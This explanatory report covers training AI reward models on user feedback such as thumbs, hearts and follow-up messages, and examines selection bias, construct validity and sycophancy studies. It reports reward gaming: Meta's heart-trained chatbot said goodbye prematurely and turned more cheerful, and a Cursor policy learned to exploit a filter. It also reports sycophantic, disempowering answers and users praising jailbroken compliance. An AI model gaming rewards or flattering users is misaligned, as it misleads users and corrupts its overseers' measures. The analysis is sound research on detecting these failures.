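$$\frac{\text{thumbs-ups}}{\text{thumbs-downs}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

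The first factor is the true odds that a user is satisfied, and the second reflects only clicking habits. Their product is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 for A and 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 for B. A reward model fitted to the rated answers with the single-answer loss learns the logarithm of this product, so each score contains an error of log(a/b). The error is −1.61 for A and −0.22 for B. It would do no harm if it were equal for both types, but the difference is larger than A's true advantage of 0.98.

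Differences this large in clicking habits are plausible. Wang and colleagues point out that people often copy a good factual answer to keep it, but rarely copy a reply in open-ended conversation, even when they like it.

Counting clicks per answer shown doesn't solve the problem. Thumbs-ups come to 0.8% for A and 2.4% for B, which is even more misleading. Thumbs-downs come to 1% and 2%, which gives the right order, but only because dissatisfied users happen to click equally often for both types. The log doesn't contain enough information to confirm that they do. For type A, it gives only s × a = 0.8% and (1 − s) × b = 1.0%. These two equations have three unknowns, and any satisfaction rate s between 0.8% and 99% fits them.

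### Song ratings at Yahoo

An analyst can find out which answers are missing by collecting some ratings that users did not choose to give. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) did this in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, using LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could rate the current song from one to five stars, and the service used their ratings to choose later songs. In August and September 2006, the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. More than 35,000 people took part, and the main analysis covers 5,400 of them who had already rated at least ten songs from the list in normal use.

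Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs that the same people had chosen to rate. A change of mood or standards does not seem to explain this, because in about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well. From a separate group of 400 listeners, the researchers estimated the probability that a song's rating would appear in the log:

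| Listener's opinion of the song | Probability of a rating in the log |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was thus about 16 times as likely to enter the log as a one-star opinion. Listeners described their own behaviour rather differently. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, and 78% said they rated songs they hated "very often", compared with 94% for songs they loved and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, attribute the lower figure for neutral songs to the design of the service. Rating was the only way to influence what LaunchCast played, so listeners had a reason to rate the songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the rest.

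The survey and the log are compatible if LaunchCast, by choosing music to suit its listeners, seldom played songs they would hate. In that case, much of the missing data was lost before listeners could decide whether to rate a song. An AI assistant's log can have the same gap. A policy trained on past feedback gives fewer of the answers that earlier users disliked, so the log then contains little evidence about those answers.

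The missing ratings made predictions much less accurate. When Marlin and colleagues trained a standard model on the self-selected ratings and tested it on the random ones, its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. Adding the probabilities in the table to the model reduced the error to 0.71. But when the model learned the probabilities mostly from the log, it did much worse and predicted two stars for nearly every missing rating. The log again provided too few equations to determine the probabilities, and ratings of randomly chosen songs by a few hundred people solved that problem.

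Developers usually test a reward model on records held back from the same log, which can lead them to pick the wrong model. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, tested several models on both kinds of ratings in the Yahoo data. The standard model predicted best on held-back songs that listeners had chosen to rate, but on random songs it did worse than the models that allowed for missing ratings. The 2011 paper gives the extreme case of a log that records only five-star ratings. A model that predicts five stars for everything would make no errors on held-back records, yet it could be as wrong as possible about all the other songs.

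Although the study used random songs, its listeners were not a random sample, because they had clicked a link to take part. Songs are also a simpler case than answers, because thousands of people can rate the same song.

### Ratings and hostile users of BlenderBot 3

Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot open to adults in the United States on a public website, provides a closer test. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 227,000 conversations from August to November 2022. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message and give a reason for a thumbs-down. About 31% of users rated at least one message, but they rated only about 4% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers then paid crowdworkers to judge samples of messages, including some that users had not rated, and used the majority verdict of three crowdworkers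 for each message.

| User's reaction | Chatbot messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Disliked: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Disliked: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Disliked: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

Most messages without a reaction were good, so a reward model that treats a missing reaction as failure would mislabel more than two million good messages. Users liked 48% of the messages they rated. With the rows weighted by size, crowdworkers would have approved about 68% of those same messages and 82% of all messages. If the crowdworkers were right, the ratings understate the chatbot's quality by 34 percentage points. About 20 of those points are measurement bias, because users and crowdworkers disagreed about the same messages. The other 14 are selection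 bias, because users were about twice as likely to react to a bad message (6.8%) as to a good one (3.3%).

This selection bias is the opposite of the one at Yahoo, where listeners mostly rated what they liked. A developer therefore can't assume that ratings make a product look better or worse than it is, and has to measure the direction of the bias for each product and each button.

Some users were also trying to provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they describe as relatively arbitrary, and about a quarter of conversations met it. Users pressed thumbs-up on 1.5% of messages in adversarial conversations, compared with 2.6% in ordinary ones. Crowdworkers judged 81% of the liked messages in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues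 concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was still genuine.

Discarding the adversarial conversations would remove the evidence a developer most needs about safety. The chatbot's messages were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in these conversations and 0.6% of the time in ordinary ones. Adversarial conversations made up only a quarter of the data but contained about three in five of the chatbot's inappropriate messages.

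Xu and colleagues instead filtered out individual users. They trained a model on part of the ratings, used it to predict the rest, and removed users whose ratings differed from its predictions too often. This slightly raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on user ratings, from 80.7% to 82.0%. But the filter can also remove sincere users with unusual needs, because they disagree with the majority as vandals do, and the accuracy figure may not reflect that loss.

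A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8%, although there were four times as many user ratings. Crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for this test, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of training on their judgements. Combining both sources gave 89.2%.

### How many random ratings a log is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for how much a non-random sample is worth. Let f be the share of all cases that the data include. Let ρ be the correlation, across all cases, between being in the data and the value of interest, such as a user's true verdict on an answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of that value. The error in the average is then exactly

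$$\text{average in the data} - \text{true average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

A random sample of n cases from a large population has an expected squared error of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Suppose that users rate 70,000 of 7 million answers, so f = 0.01, and that ρ = 0.005. Then n_eff = 0.0101 × 40,000, or about 400, which means the 70,000 ratings are about as informative as ratings of 400 randomly chosen answers.

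Even a correlation of 0.005 between satisfaction and leaving a rating can make the ratings misleading, and the difference in behaviour is hard to notice. If half of all users are satisfied, this correlation means that 1.05% of satisfied users and 0.95% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The ratings would then be 52.5% positive when the true figure is 50%. The usual 95% margin of error for 70,000 ratings is about 0.4 percentage points, so an analyst who relied on it would confidently rule out the true figure.

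The number of ratings enters the formula only through f. Meng gives the example of a survey of 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people. From a large study of the 2016 election, Meng estimates that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. The 2.3 million answers are therefore also only about as accurate as 400 randomly sampled ones. If a product grows a hundredfold while its users keep the same habits, the error stays the same but the apparent margin of error shrinks to a tenth. Random sampling avoids this because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 0.0004 for 7 million answers.

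The loss can be severe. BlenderBot's users rated 3.9% of messages, and the correlation between a message having a rating and crowdworkers judging it good was about −0.07. The effective sample size was therefore about eight, meaning that even if crowdworkers had relabelled all 107,000 rated messages, their labels would have estimated the chatbot's overall quality about as accurately as labels for eight randomly chosen messages.

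The formula covers only selection bias and assumes that the recorded values are correct. It also applies to averages, but a reward model has to rank answers, so a developer should apply it separately to each kind of answer and compare the errors. A developer can't calculate ρ from the log alone, because the log contains only recorded cases. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when they know the true result, but a developer needs some other outside measurement, such as verdicts on randomly chosen answers.

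### Checks for each stage

Some losses show up in simple counts, while others require looking at cases that the log leaves out.

| Stage | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Survey the people the product is meant to serve, and compare their languages and tasks with those in the log | An intended group is rare or absent |
| Permission | Where the terms allow it, compare total counts of messages, languages and features between accounts inside and outside the training data | The excluded accounts use the product differently, or some users appear only in rated conversations |
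| Deletion | Count records by subject and reaction on the day users create them, and again after 30 and 90 days | Some subjects, or conversations with thumbs-downs, disappear faster |
| Reaction | Have outside raters judge a random sample that includes unrated answers, or ask randomly chosen users | Good and bad answers draw reactions at different rates, and the gap varies between kinds of answer |
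| Filtering | Record the reason for each discard, read a random sample of discards, and compare discard rates between policy versions | The filter removes sincere users, or removes more records as training goes on |

Comparing policy versions matters because a policy can learn to exploit a filter, as Cursor's did when engineers discarded records with faulty tool calls (the model's requests to run other software). To measure deletion, the developer has to save the first day's counts that day, because nobody can reconstruct them after the records are deleted.

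The check on reactions does not need many answers. In the example of types A and B, accurate verdicts on 400 random answers of each type would put A near 80% and B near 60%, with margins of error of about 4 and 5 points, which is enough to show that the ranking is reversed. The developer could also use the verdicts to estimate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click for each type, which it would need to know to reweight the existing ratings.

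## Checking what a click, heart or thumbs-up measures

Reweighting can correct for differences in who reacted, but not for ambiguity in what a reaction meant. A thumbs-up may mean "this was right", "this was kind" or "thanks, goodbye". Psychologists who design tests use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A written arithmetic test, for example, has poor construct validity for pupils who struggle to read the questions. To have construct validity, a reward signal has to track the quality of answers, and do so equally well for every kind of answer the policy might give.

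### A signal can track quality and still rank answers wrongly

Suppose that people ask an assistant about plans they have made. Some answers agree with the plan and others point out a flaw. In this invented example, every user rates every answer:

| | Agreeing answers | Correcting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that meet the user's need | 50% | 70% |
| Thumbs-up rate when the answer meets the need | 95% | 80% |
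| Thumbs-up rate when it does not | 70% | 20% |
| Thumbs-up rate overall | 82.5% | 62% |

For both kinds, users like good answers more often than bad ones. In a pool with equal numbers of each kind, 72% of the liked answers and 30% of the disliked ones met the user's need, so an overall check would make the button look useful. But a policy trained on the button will learn to agree, even though agreeing is the worse choice.

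For answers of kind k, let q be the share that meet the need, h the thumbs-up rate among those that do, and f the rate among those that do not. The overall thumbs-up rate is

$$p_k = f_k + q_k\,(h_k - f_k)$$

As with two model versions, ranking kinds of answer by their thumbs-ups is sure to be correct only if h and f are the same for every kind. A developer therefore has to estimate h and f separately for each kind.

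### Meta's reward model for hearts

Han and colleagues turned to user signals because annotators follow the developer's predefined guidelines, which may miss what users care about. They argue that developers should aim to satisfy users rather than annotators.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot could hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart. The researchers picked this signal because it was common enough, clearly positive and associated with continued use. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million examples. Raising the share inflates the predicted probabilities but should not change how the answers rank, because it adds roughly the same constant (the natural logarithm of 111, or 4.7) to every answer's log odds.

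The reward model separated hearted from other answers fairly well. Given one of each from 5,000 later conversations, it scored the hearted answer higher about 85% of the time. Training on unpaired answers did not seem to be a serious handicap. In a side experiment, the researchers took a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels lost only about 3% in accuracy at ranking pairs. Because the labels came from annotators who had seen both answers, the experiment tests the format of the data and not the meaning of hearts.

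The researchers then scored ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave a heart when they tried it.

### What a correlation of 0.95 can establish

That comparison checks predicted heart rates against actual ones, so it can't show whether hearts reflect quality. Suppose users gave hearts only to farewells, and the ten versions differed in how often they said goodbye. A reward model that recognised farewells would predict the heart rates almost perfectly, even if the version with the most farewells gave the worst advice.

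The correlation does tie the reward model closely to whatever hearts measure. Let R be a version's average score, H its live heart rate and Q its true quality. The correlation between R and Q must then lie in the range

$$\rho_{RQ} \in \rho_{RH}\,\rho_{HQ} \pm \sqrt{(1-\rho_{RH}^2)(1-\rho_{HQ}^2)}$$

If scores had a correlation of 0.95 with hearts, and hearts had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the correlation between scores and quality would be between 0.20 and 0.75. If the correlation between hearts and quality were −0.5, the range would be −0.75 to −0.20. As scores predict hearts more accurately, the range narrows around the correlation between hearts and quality, whether that correlation is positive or negative.

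The result does support one use that Han and colleagues propose for the model, which is spotting releases that would lower the rate at which users give hearts. They add that the model needs separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone. Their wider conclusion, that hearts are a solid proxy for user satisfaction, needs evidence from outside the hearts data. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to win hearts, so the correlation also could not show what such training would do.

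### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

The researchers trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both fitted to annotators' judgements. The hearts reward was weighted 0 in one copy, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

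| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the hearts model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million answers, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

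The 95% confidence interval for the gain in hearts is about 1% to 19% with the smaller weight and 19% to 37% with the larger. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but some users presumably sent many prompts, so the true uncertainty is greater. An interval that accounted for this might include zero for the smaller weight.

Only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, so the drops in helpfulness that Han and colleagues report as 4% and 16% can't be interpreted as percentages. A difference of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 56% of the time.

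The policy learned to say goodbye before users were ready to go because users tended to give a heart as they left a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the largest hearts weight answered each message with another farewell. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

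But the word "bye" accounts for little of the increase in hearts. If messages containing it draw hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% should add only about 2% to the total, but the total rose 28%. Other ways of closing a conversation may explain some of the rest. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Average length barely changed. A developer who filtered out the word "bye" would therefore leave most of the change in place. Han and colleagues also found that the hearts model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals.

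Over-optimisation often raises the predicted reward but not the real one. At Meta, real hearts rose along with predicted hearts, so neither retraining the model on fresh hearts nor testing it against them would have exposed the problem.

How bad the problem was depends partly on whether one trusts users or annotators more. The helpfulness score reflects annotators' judgements, which Han and colleagues set out to supplement, so its fall could mean that users and annotators want different things. Some users may well have been glad to see fewer questions like "How can I help you further?", but saying goodbye to someone who has not finished is much harder to defend. To decide the less obvious cases, the developer would need a third measure, such as an expert's check of the facts or the user's own rating a day later.

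### Hearts and returning users

The researchers had one piece of evidence from outside the hearts data. They tested whether new users' reactions on their first day predicted who would be active 8 to 14 days later. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of returning (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning) change with each factor. They adjusted for several other factors, including how many prompts and image requests the user made on the first day.

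| Ten-point increase in the share of answers with | Change in the odds of returning |
|---|---|
| A heart | +8% |
| A thumbs-up | +5% |
| A thumbs-down | −7% |

For someone with a 50% chance of returning, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52%. Although only 0.1% of all messages receive a heart, a user who sends ten messages and gives one heart has raised their own share from zero to 10%, an increase of ten percentage points.

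This regression compares users, not the answers that a reward model has to compare. People who arrive enthusiastic or wanting company may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the chatbot tells them. The number of prompts on the first day reflects some of that enthusiasm, but probably not all. Even if hearts identified satisfied users perfectly, those users might give them to the last message of a good conversation instead of the message that helped.

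The figures also don't show that hearts are a better signal than thumbs-ups. Han and colleagues call all three associations statistically significant but give no confidence intervals, and a ten-point step may be much rarer for one reaction than for another.

In their live test, the researchers assigned users to the three versions at random, so comparing the groups' retention could have shown whether training on hearts made people more likely to return. They report the groups' heart rates but not their retention. Even a clear gain in retention would not show that people came back because the assistant had served them well, since people also say they would return to an assistant that flatters them.

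### Thumbs ratings for conversations that could mislead

Thumbs ratings have a similar weakness when users do not know that an answer has harmed them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this with data from Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could

- leave a user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a persecution story;
- replace the user's own moral judgement, for example by declaring a partner "toxic";
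- take over a personal decision or action, for example by scripting a romantic exchange that the user sends word for word.

They call this *disempowerment potential*, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand contained a severe case of even the most common form, false beliefs.

The researchers took 563,612 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025, and used an AI classifier to grade each one for the three patterns. Users had given a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the sample. For all three patterns, the thumbs-up rate was higher among interactions with moderate or severe potential.

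The researchers also looked for signs in the text that the harm had happened. The share of positive ratings was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that was not really theirs. The signs used to identify this second group often included expressions of regret, which partly explains the low ratings. The contrast still makes sense, because a user who regrets sending a message can mark the conversation down, while one who still believes something false has no reason to.

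Sharma and colleagues list important limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it cannot show which answer the user liked. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Rating is also voluntary, so the users who do it may differ from those who don't.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. Positive ratings rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially after May. If two-thirds of these conversations came from June or later, and users rated them exactly as they rated other conversations from the same months, about 81% of their ratings would be positive. The paper reports the same pattern across subjects but no comparison within months.

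A higher rating is also a sign of poor validity only if the answer was in fact worse. In one example from their appendix, a tired user who has a deadline and has not eaten asks the assistant to "just decide". Two answers give nearly the same advice, which is to eat first and then go back to work. One gives it as an instruction, which counts as supporting disempowerment, and the other hands the decision back to the user. Many people in that state might reasonably prefer the instruction. The researchers found that their grader sometimes treated answers with identical advice differently because one included a phrase such as "you know best".

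That example comes from a test of a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations with Claude's help, choosing ones likely to draw out disempowering answers. They sampled 32 answers to each and had the preference model pick the best from sets of increasing size. The rate of disempowering answers changed little as the sets grew. This shows that an ordinary preference model cannot be relied on to cancel a bias that thumbs data introduce. The test does not show what a reward model trained only on thumbs ratings would choose, because Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

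### Do people rate flattery higher?

Experiments can supply the comparison that the Claude data lack, because researchers can randomly assign people to different answers. Several have tested *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with or praise of the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The answers either endorsed or disapproved of what the participant had done.

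Participants rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of returning for similar advice about 13% higher. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. A friendlier, more human tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings, which suggests that participants were responding to the endorsement itself. For the imagined disputes, the community's verdict is an outside standard, so the higher ratings are fairly good evidence of measurement bias. However, Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so the difference may reflect a dislike of being criticised more than a liking for being flattered.

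Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral assistant with the same instructions on tone. When 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging assistant more often cited objective advice.

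In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, participants found conversations with a sycophantic assistant more helpful than those with a neutral one. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This effect is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but it suggests that a rating collected after each conversation can miss harm that builds up over weeks.

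More flattery does not always raise ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the normal version of an OpenAI model with versions instructed to put accuracy first, flatter mildly or flatter heavily. In tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the normal version 59.6% and the heavy flatterer 8.7%. When 200 people discussed policy questions with the four versions, they gave the accuracy-first version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the normal version. The two flattering versions were rated no higher than the normal one, perhaps because the normal one already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time.

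The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions and satisfaction in discussions of matters with no correct answer, such as the four-day week, so these participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler tone. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions of the assistant.

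Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that ratings can fall when flattery becomes extreme. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts and AI answers that ranged from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive answers and declined as the praise grew. The decline was smaller in some personal relationship conflicts, where the most effusive answers seemed warmer than the merely flattering ones. Participants also had to say whether each assistant was just telling them what they wanted to hear, which may have made them more alert to flattery than ordinary users are.

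Across all four sets of experiments, people tended to give lower ratings to answers that challenged them. The evidence that people rate heavy flattery above ordinary friendliness is mixed and depends on the setting. The main danger is therefore that a reward model will undervalue answers that correct the user, by different amounts in different kinds of conversation. Selection bias cannot explain these results, since the researchers asked every participant for ratings. But the ratings came from survey questions put to recruited participants, so the size of the effect on a real thumbs-up button remains uncertain.

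The experiments also give some reason to listen to users. Yu and Rau's participants valued moderate support, and annotators told to ignore it would miss part of what makes an answer good. In another of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated sycophantic answers much higher than neutral ones for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but about the same for practical information. Users can apparently distinguish feeling understood from receiving useful information when asked about each separately, but a single heart or thumbs-up combines the two.

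### Testing a signal before training on it

Before training, a developer can look for these problems by listing ways a policy might change to get more reactions, such as agreeing more, correcting users less, saying goodbye sooner or becoming more cheerful. For each change, reviewers can then compare answers that received the reaction with answers that did not.

A purely random sample won't work for a rare signal, because 400 answers at Meta's heart rate would be expected to contain fewer than one heart. The developer should instead draw, say, 200 hearted and 200 unhearted answers of each kind. Suppose that the reviews and the log give these invented results:

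| | Warm answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate in the log | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| Good answers among those with hearts | 60% | 80% |
| Good answers among those without | 60% | 60% |

Because hearts are so rare, about 60% of all answers of each kind are good. Bayes' rule then gives the heart rate among good answers:

$$h_k = \frac{\Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{heart},\, k)\; p_k}{\Pr(\text{good} \mid k)}$$

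For plain answers, h is 0.80 × 0.05% / 0.60, or 0.067%, and the same calculation for bad ones gives an f of 0.025%. A heart is therefore some evidence of quality among plain answers, but not among warm answers, where h and f are both 0.20%. A bad warm answer is three times as likely to get a heart as a good plain one. With 200 reviews in each group, the margins of error on the shares of good answers are about 6 to 7 percentage points, small enough to detect differences as large as the one for plain answers.

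Once a reward model exists, developers can test it with even less effort by editing some answers and scoring them again. For example, adding a cheerful goodbye to a thousand unfinished conversations should not raise their scores. If it does, the developers have found a flaw that a policy can exploit, without exposing any users to it.

The choice of reviewer matters as much as the number of reviews. Experts can check facts, but only users can say whether an answer comforted them or a letter expressed what they meant. A developer who judges user feedback by the annotators' guidelines will count every difference between those guidelines and users' priorities as an error in the feedback, including the differences that made it worth collecting.

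## Extracting feedback from what users write next

A reply such as "No, in kilometres please" tells the developer what the answer lacked, which a thumbs-down does not. Such remarks are also far more common than button presses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 0.6% of turns, while a language model found complaints in about 7% of turns and praise in about 1%.

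### Turning a message into a label

A developer usually extracts text feedback in three steps:

1. Select the conversations in which the user wrote at least twice.
2. Have a language model label each user message after the first as praise, as some kind of complaint or as neither.
3. Attach the label to the answer just before that message, so that the prompt, the answer and the label form one training example.

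Many projects use the feedback categories from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). One of the researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them.

| Category | What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again, often in other words | 37 |
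| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have contained | 24 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and explains how to fix it | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | 13 |
| Positive feedback | Thanks the assistant or confirms that the answer worked | 9 |

Complaints are often hard to distinguish from ordinary curiosity. One user asked how the model worked and then whether it could run on a home computer. The labelling model classified the follow-up as a request for missing information, while the researchers considered it a new question.

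The method also covers only conversations that continue. About two-thirds of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were excluded because they had no follow-up message. Some of those users had got what they needed, and others had given up. Users who do continue may still not mention an error. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions, points out that programmers often fix small mistakes themselves, so the log contains more complaints about some kinds of error than others.

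A correction need not mean that the answer failed, either. In long tasks, people often use corrections to steer the work. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that programmers corrected, rejected or interrupted a coding assistant in about half of all turns. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, and human readers gave similar ratings to a sample of 100 sessions.

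### How often the labels are right

Researchers test labels by having two people read the same messages independently. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the readers agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If each reader finds feedback in 20% of messages, they will agree on 68% by chance, so agreeing on 90% gives a kappa of 0.69. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached 0.65 on whether a message contained feedback.

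The labelling model did much worse than the human readers. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (43% precision), and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases (57% recall). It never confused praise with complaints, but its confidence scores didn't help find the errors, because it gave the top score to over 96% of its labels.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, ran a more demanding test. They labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Their kappas were 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for sorting messages into praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 for the detailed categories. They then gave the task to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with improved instructions:

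| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Short excerpts that always end in feedback | 100% | 69.2% |
| Every follow-up in whole conversations | 61.1% | 35.9% |

The model's perfect precision on excerpts means little, because there were almost no chances for a false alarm. Developers have to label whole conversations, and on those the published error rates imply that 67% of messages contained feedback. Flagging messages at random would therefore have been more precise than using the model. When the labels were scored by type, only 30% of the model's complaint labels and 26% of its praise labels were correct. Those figures imply that far fewer messages contained feedback, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile, but the labels look poor in both.

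A better model would not solve the whole problem, because many dissatisfied users never say so. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect dissatisfaction from a user's next message, using 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that disappointed them. The score is roughly the model's average precision as it flags more messages, and guessing would score 17.8%. The best models scored about 33% and GPT-5.1 about 26%. One small model scored 32% when it saw only the assistant's answer and not the user's reaction.

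GPT-5.1's score fell to about 20% when it was given the answer and the reaction together, which is how developers normally set up the task. In one error that Saito and colleagues describe, the user had moved on to another piece of code, and the model apparently classified the change of subject as a complaint. Similarly, Nam and colleagues' model often classified pasted error messages as anger, so they separated out the pasted text and scored only the programmer's own words.

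### Praise for answers that should have been refusals

Even correctly labelled feedback can train a reward model to favour the wrong responses. Liu and colleagues used software to score the toxicity of prompts that led to praise, prompts that led to complaints and randomly chosen prompts. In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read the prompts and found that users tended to praise the assistant for answering improper requests. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

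Because praise is rare, a small group of such users can supply a noticeable share of it. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to score harmful answers highly. Complaints seem less affected. Fewer than 3% of the assistants' answers were refusals, and refusals were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among other answers, so most complaints were about something else.

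### Gains on short questions but not on long ones

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 exchanges from each log, had GPT-4o-mini write better answers, and trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate them. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint, and in another it answered the prompt afresh. For comparison, they also trained directly on the praise and complaint labels, without any new answers. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are about five times as long. These are the scores for training data from WildChat:

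| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaint labels only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

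Using the user's complaint in training gave the best scores on short questions, but on long ones it did worse than ignoring the complaint. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow the stated request less closely. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model and would have happened without feedback.

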